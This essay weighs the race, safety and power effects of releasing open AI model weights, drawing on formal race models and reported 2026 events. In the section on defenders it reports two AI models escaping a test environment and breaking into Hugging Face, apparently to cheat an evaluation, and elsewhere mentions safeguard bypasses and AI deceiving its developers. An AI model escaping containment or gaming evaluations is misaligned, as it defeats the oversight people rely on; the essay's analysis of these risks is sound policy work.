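Bostrom thought a developer might get the benefits of openness without losing its lead by publishing early and closing later, since ideas published long before AGI would have spread by then anyway. OpenAI's founders had much the same plan. But if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, others can't treat its openness as a promise to share AGI.

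### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the danger of a close race into a simple model. Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

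In one example, two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The follower can then win by choosing a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The follower would have only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, but it takes the risk because losing is worth nothing to it.

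The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the follower cannot win even without precautions. The follower's highest possible score is 0.5, so the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which equals its lead. The leader then wins, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If a published method raised the follower's capability to 0.7, the leader could keep a safety level of at most 0.1, and the probability of disaster would rise to 90%.

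Less enmity makes the race safer. For teams that know each other's capabilities, the general rule is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the leader in the first example could choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still win by accepting a safety level just below 0.3, but it would do as well by letting the leader win, since that is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3.

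So release could either raise or lower safety. It reduces the lead, but it might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. If a release halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety level would not change. Bostrom later made a similar point about commitments to share the benefits of AI, because a team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

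The race in the model is harsher than a real one because teams choose their safety level once, the winner takes everything, and a tiny difference in score decides who wins.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, with what happens when they know only their own or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

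| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would win it. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, since the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

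Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the result about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. They replaced it with a probability. If two teams' scores after allowing for safety are k₁ and k₂, team 1 wins with probability

P = e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 wins about 65% of the time if m is 2, but more than 99% of the time if m is 20. Only when m is high is it more dangerous for everyone's capabilities to be public than for teams to know only their own. Otherwise publicity helps, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the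 atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

A larger lead isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a larger gap between the states lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind may gamble because it has little to lose. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) showed a similar tendency, though this came from an exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game. A release that helps a distant follower catch up could therefore make it less desperate or turn it into a serious competitor.

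A leader could also share its technology with one rival if that rival agrees to leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a model in which this is worthwhile for the leader if the rival is not too close behind. A leader that publishes its technology for everyone gets no promise from its rivals to leave the race.

Recent economic models support the worry about having more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that as the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

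The number of organisations making open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones, according to research that Björkegren cites. But most open-weight developers are well behind the leading ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on how far it is ahead of the second team. So a single release that brought a well-funded developer within a month of the leader would affect the leader's safety, while ten more developers who were a year behind would not.

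### If everyone published at once

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's about openness. He modelled the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but a laboratory that slows down may lose a commercial prize. It accepts another month's delay only if

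V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is how much a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Gan used three laboratories, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, so a laboratory will accept a month's delay only if it lowers H by at least about 0.08. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, this lowers that probability by about two percentage points.

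If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the term for the prize would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so it would weigh all of the added danger instead of a third of it. This would leave only r on the right-hand side, so the laboratory would accept a month's delay that lowered H by only 0.0025. In Gan's example, this lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, not from data, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

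Bostrom and Gan disagree because they imagine different kinds of openness. Bostrom feared that a reckless team would take the published work and then go ahead alone. In Gan's ideal case, the team could not do this because it would have to publish its next discovery too. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can read whatever the others publish.

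Today's arrangement is much closer to what Bostrom feared. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their work, and OpenAI and Anthropic can use it while keeping their own best results secret. The leaders still have strong reasons to race each other.

Open models might weaken that incentive, because the leader gains less from its head start if customers can get a similar model a few months later for a fraction of the price. Halving κ in Gan's model lengthens the period from 18 months to 29 and lowers the risk to 49%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly found that a mutual pause between countries is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller. However, a developer that can charge high prices only until an open model catches up also has a reason to hurry its next model out, as Altman did after R1. Open models that arrive months later would also do little to reduce the value of winning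 if the first company to build AGI could use it to gain a permanent lead.

### Rivals already at full speed

Open release cannot make closed developers try harder if they are already going as fast as they can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, came to a similar view. He used to think openness would cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he now expects rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing even if the American public doesn't.

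Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and he wants outside scientists to be able to study them and criticise the evidence that they are safe. He suggests that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model the companies are still using internally. He did not conclude that companies should publish their weights, which he still wants to keep away from terrorists. His change of mind therefore supports telling people about capabilities much more than it supports open release.

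His argument is also about effort, but release affects knowledge too. A follower already working as hard as it can will still go faster if it gets a better method. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the follower was always determined to win, but publishing the method still reduced the leader's safety by two-thirds.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leader in a close race can slow down, at least briefly. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

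Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It still released GPT-6 Astra that month and remained one of the leading developers in November.

The pauses count against the strongest reading of Kokotajlo's claim, since OpenAI was evidently not racing as hard as it could. Anthropic's response fits the claim better. Bostrom's worry also still stands, because two weeks is much shorter than six months and because OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's August announcement did not mention open-weight models. The company paused because of the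 danger of its own systems, and the rivals with most to gain were closed developers.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who also heads a leading laboratory, agreed but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and then models two firms that can each stop for good. In the model, if the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop provided the other does. But if it takes too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes.

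Hassabis later backed Amodei's September call for slower progress. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the American government to help develop the tools for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that paper's model, firms find it harder to hold back together when each can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Openness about capabilities would help by exposing violations sooner, and it does not require publishing weights. But in *Racing to Ruin*, when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each one to wait for the other to stop first.

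### A common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, turned the idea of pacing into a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T to the T tokens that actually appear in a text, then

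perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum that no developer could go below.

Altman supported the proposal, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman asked other developers to join them in pledging never to build superintelligence in a way that gave up human control. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* noted that Pachocki had not said what the first limit would be or when it would take effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both support slowing down in principle, but neither has committed to a particular pace.

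Open weights would make such a limit easier to check in one respect, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a chosen text and calculate its perplexity. With a closed model, outsiders usually have to trust the developer's figure or an auditor's. But if someone published the weights of a model that had crossed the limit, nobody could recall them.

An agreement would also have to include the right developers. Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed in September. The Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models did not sign it. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster.

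If the six signatories stopped at a common limit, open-weight developers seven months behind would reach it about seven months later at their present pace. The signatories would then have to bring those developers into the agreement or be overtaken. If one of those developers published a model at the limit, any company or government with enough compute could train it further without having joined the agreement.

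## Whether open release makes the outcome more dangerous or more beneficial

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, rather than, for example, deceiving the laboratory that built it. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that have advanced AI to use it for the common good. If an AI faithfully helps a criminal or a dictator, the control problem has been solved but the political problem has not. Open release can help with one of these problems while making the other worse.

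### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The best-known argument against release is that someone could fail to control what they build. The blogger Scott Alexander made it in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a version that anyone could build from Model T engine parts and sent instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong would destroy half the world, and within a week two such mistakes had destroyed all of it.

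An interviewer asked OpenAI's founders whether sharing AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong person to worry about, because he did not expect anyone to be able to control the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins a fair race because he skips years of testing. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a large lead. If he publishes his work before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

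The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people have the design. If each of n holders independently has a 1% chance of being reckless enough to switch it on, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 1% for one holder, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500.

Alexander assumed that AI was hard to control and that its abilities might rise very suddenly. He conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because many people would then have roughly equal AIs and nobody could dominate. But he thought a monopoly was a much smaller danger than extinction. Microsoft's dominance had not lasted, and he expected a government to act before any company became even a quarter as powerful as that government.

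Hibbard replied three months later by asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. Volkswagen had lied about what its emissions software did, and trade secrecy had protected the lie. Hibbard most feared companies whose AI would subtly manipulate people in conversation. Alexander trusted governments to regulate such companies, but Hibbard thought AI was so complex that the companies would steer their regulators unless the public could see what the AI was for.

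Hibbard also doubted that AI would improve suddenly. Alexander had suggested that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might only require simulating ten times as many neurons. Hibbard pointed out that larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, so each increase in size may be harder than the last. He also expected governments to be able to find a secret AI because of the computing power it would need.

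A decade later, Alexander revised his view for a similar reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could run a leading laboratory. He now thinks people who download a model can use it but not improve on it, and he is neutral about open weights.

This reply to the 2015 essay relies on the race argument's first premise, that AGI takes enormous resources. If that is true, an unfinished design is useful only to the few Dr. Amorals rich enough to finish it. The reply is weaker if someone publishes a finished AGI, because running a model takes far less compute than training it, and governments could hardly find everyone who owned a server like the one Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

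### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

OpenAI's founders expected many AIs, in many people's hands, to stop the occasional bad one. Bostrom doubted that this would solve the control problem. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. He also expected openness to make AIs more alike, because developers would reuse the same code, and AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw.

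Suppose five developers each have an AI, and each AI has a 20% chance of a serious control flaw. If the designs are independent, the chance that all five are flawed is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, so there will almost always be a sound AI to help contain a flawed one. If all five are copies of one published model, that chance is 20%. But copying also lowers the chance that at least one AI is flawed, from 67% with independent designs to 20%. Copying is therefore worse if sound AIs can contain a flawed one, and better if a single flawed AI is enough to cause a disaster.

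Bostrom was not sure that people would do well even if different AIs held each other in check. He compared humanity's position to that of small principalities in seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped a strong ally would protect them.

### More people checking the work

Secrecy makes AI harder to control because few people can check whether it is safe. In the AI Futures Project's essay against secret development, Daniel Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the latest AI is trustworthy, and a similarly tiny group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared it would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding it was safe. Kokotajlo expects the builders of AGI to have equally serious arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He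 thinks openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into the problem of controlling AI.

Outsiders would also work on making AI more capable, so openness might speed up both safety and capability work. Bostrom gave two reasons why it could help safety more. First, a developer soon notices when its AI cannot do a task but may not notice that the AI is unsafe, so wishful thinking lasts longer about safety than about capability. Second, outsiders are less likely to profit from faster development. The second reason does not apply to an exceptionally altruistic team, but Bostrom observed that most teams will believe this of themselves.

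Outsiders can do much of this work without the weights. Kokotajlo would let them use the models through a monitored connection, and a developer can give auditors fuller access. But the developer then chooses its own critics. Open release lets anyone study a model's internal workings, including people the developer would not have invited.

A drawback of open release is that flaws are harder to fix. A closed developer can correct its model for every user at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that an open-weight developer cannot make people install a corrected version, and that products built on the model inherit its flaws. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

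### What attackers do with open models

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about misuse, which is part of the political problem. A closed developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and ban users. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do with it, and they can retrain it to stop refusing.

Licences offer little protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models had been put to Chinese military use, which their licence prohibited. They add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

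Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with some cybersecurity data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training, though the model may also lose useful abilities.

Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows that safeguards can be weak even before anyone tampers with them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can fix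 their models after such a discovery.

Attackers use open models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that Russian hackers have retrained open models instead of developing AI from scratch.

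The warnings show that open release helps some attackers, but not how many attacks it causes, since attackers who bought access from resellers did not need open release. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed organisations for tolerating those weaknesses for far too long.

It makes sense to judge a single release by how much danger it adds to what people can already do. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk and warn that small increases compound. If each of ten successive models raises the risk of a serious attack by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, even though each developer could truthfully say its own model made little difference.

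### What defenders do with open models

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse the attack, but they declined because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 and quickly contained the intrusion. Because they ran the model on their own computers, no attack data left the company, Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reported.

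Hugging Face needed the same lack of refusals that worried SaferAI. The case is also evidence against assuming that closed models are safer, since a closed developer's models carried out the attack. But it doesn't prove that defenders need open weights. OpenAI soon added Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a closed model might have been enough. Getting approved in advance is harder for small organisations, which may not realise they need approval until someone attacks them.

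Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different targets. A software company can use an open model to find and fix weaknesses in its own code before attackers find them, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot easily update.

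Alexander accepts that criminals will use open models, but doubts that this will destroy civilisation before governments react. He expects AI to make a biological attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly. He thinks the first deaths would lead governments to ban open weights, so he sees little point in fighting for a ban now. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a small attack might not come first as a warning.

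A ban would stop new releases, but it would not recall the models people already had. Alexander's plan to wait therefore works only if the last model published before the ban is not yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Who ends up with the power

Supporters of open release say that no small group should control AI. In July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations made this case in a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which IT-Online reproduces in *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). They argue that competition keeps the gains from AI widely shared. They also warn that relying only on closed models would create dangerous single points of failure, according to Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026).

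Many of the signatories stood to profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out the computers. OpenAI is a more surprising supporter, since it sells access to closed models. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that OpenAI signed the letter later.

Goertzel had made a broader case in *Transparent AGI*. He thought critics of openness considered only one of three possible failures:

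1. A malicious group gets hold of an AGI and things go wrong.
2. A group with broadly beneficial goals has an AGI, but things go wrong anyway.
3. A group with narrow goals, such as profit or national security, has an AGI and things go wrong.

Goertzel accepted that openness probably makes the first failure more likely. But he suspected that AGI built in the open would be more robust and more beneficial, because its contributors would be more varied and free from commercial goals. If so, secrecy would raise the risk of the second failure and especially the third. He also expected a company's secret AGI to anger the public, and a military one to provoke an arms race. He did not claim to have a decisive argument.

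Goertzel's comparison supports open collaboration better than it supports most of today's open-weight releases. When a company like Moonshot publishes a model it built in private, malicious users can get the model, but it wasn't developed by the varied team with broad goals that was supposed to make the AI better. The release still has one of the benefits Goertzel wanted, since Moonshot no longer has the only copy.

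Kokotajlo used to think that good people could stop bad people from seizing power with AGI by building it first. He now expects good people to be tempted to seize power too. The leaders of a project might fear that if they gave up power, they would stand trial for reckless decisions they had made, and they could ask their AI how to avoid that. He also expects them to share the secret with the president, because a president already involved would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

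A monopoly is also less likely if there are several closed developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their projects. The merged project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to its makers. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI. A government could impose checks on the project but might later remove them, whereas competitors have to sell good products to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

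That is an argument for having several developers, but it doesn't require them to publish their weights. Competing companies that sell access to everyone would avoid many of the same dangers while keeping the weights from criminals. But the companies could collude, or a government could take control of them all. People with their own copies of a model would then still have access that nobody could withdraw, but they would have much less power than the leading developer if they could afford to run only one copy while it ran millions.

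Spreading power widely is also dangerous if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom gave the example of a destructive microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely it is that one will release it. He thought a few groups with advanced AI could more easily agree on how to prevent this. He judged that, on balance, the political effects of a closer race would raise the risk of human extinction.

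Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might disagree. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that even a small share would be enough for almost anyone, so getting some share matters most. A close race makes it less likely that one group will keep everything.

### How the state of the race changes the answer

| State of the race | Effect of release on safety | Effect of release on power | Policy that fits best |
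|---|---|---|---|
| Closed actors are years ahead | Adds little to the danger from the leaders, but still helps criminals | Barely weakens the leaders | Openness about the leaders' abilities, goals and safety work |
| Closed actors are months ahead | Spreads dangers that defenders have had some time to prepare for | Limits a monopoly, unless the leaders can make decisive use of a few months | Delayed release, with early access for defenders |
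| Open projects are level | Spreads new dangers to everyone at once | Does most to prevent a monopoly | Staged access, with tests before each step |

If closed actors are years ahead, open release is probably beneficial on balance. Researchers and small businesses get useful models, and the leaders' much stronger systems can help contain any harm. But release does almost nothing to limit the leaders' power, so the public has more to gain from knowing what they are doing. Open models can still cause harm, because the damage an attacker can do depends on the weakness of the target as well as the ability of the model. An attacker might be able to use a model several years behind the leaders to break into a poorly maintained hospital network.

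Closed actors are currently months ahead, and Alexander points out that this gives defenders some warning. Defenders can use the latest closed model to find and fix weaknesses before an open model with the same abilities appears. This helps software that updates itself the most and hospitals with old equipment the least. Defenders get less warning if a company keeps its strongest model secret. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it.

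If closed developers are months ahead, the case is stronger for openly releasing models whose abilities defenders have had time to prepare for. The case for releasing AGI itself is less clear. If the first AGI could quickly make itself much more capable, its owner might gain a permanent monopoly before an open version arrived. If progress stayed gradual, the owner would have much less to monopolise once an open AGI arrived six months later.

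Release has its greatest benefit and its greatest danger when open projects are level with closed ones. Nobody can learn from a stronger closed model what the new one might do, and a rich, unscrupulous actor, the "Dr. Amoral" of Alexander's 2015 essay, can start from the best AI in the world. The essay's argument fits this case best. Open collaborative projects would be in a particularly difficult position because a project like Marin publishes its work as it goes along, while a company can finish a model in private, test it and then decide whether to publish. Even if the open project withheld the final weights, a well-funded actor could follow the published method and train its own version.

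### Policies between open and closed

Delayed release makes sense if closed models are months ahead, because the delay gives defenders longer to prepare. Zhipu AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was long enough to fix some software but not to replace old equipment, so it would be better to base the delay on how much defenders have repaired. Whether a delay works also depends on other developers because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

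With staged access, a developer lets progressively larger groups use a model. It might begin with a few auditors, then sell access online, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and publish the weights last. Özcan and colleagues want developers to make models more open only when credible evidence shows they can manage the risks. Staged access suits a model that matches the best in the world, because nobody yet knows what people will do with it. The developer can reverse every step except the last. Until it publishes the weights, though, it decides who may use the model, which is what many supporters of release want to prevent.

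Openness about safety work is useful whoever is ahead. Bostrom called it "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much other information, since every developer can use a better way of controlling AI. This openness matters most when closed actors are years ahead and outsiders have no comparable model to study. Kokotajlo also proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and let employees criticise the safety evidence in public.

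Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested publishing the part of an AGI's code that defines its goal but not the part that works out how to achieve it. Outsiders could then check whose values the AGI would serve without being able to run it. This would be harder with today's language models, because their behaviour comes largely from their training data and nobody can simply read their goals in the code. A developer can publish how it wants a model to behave, but outsiders still have to test whether the model behaves that way.

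All of these policies depend on a developer being able to keep its weights secret until it chooses to publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements would be quick, but others, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and defenders might not know they needed to prepare.
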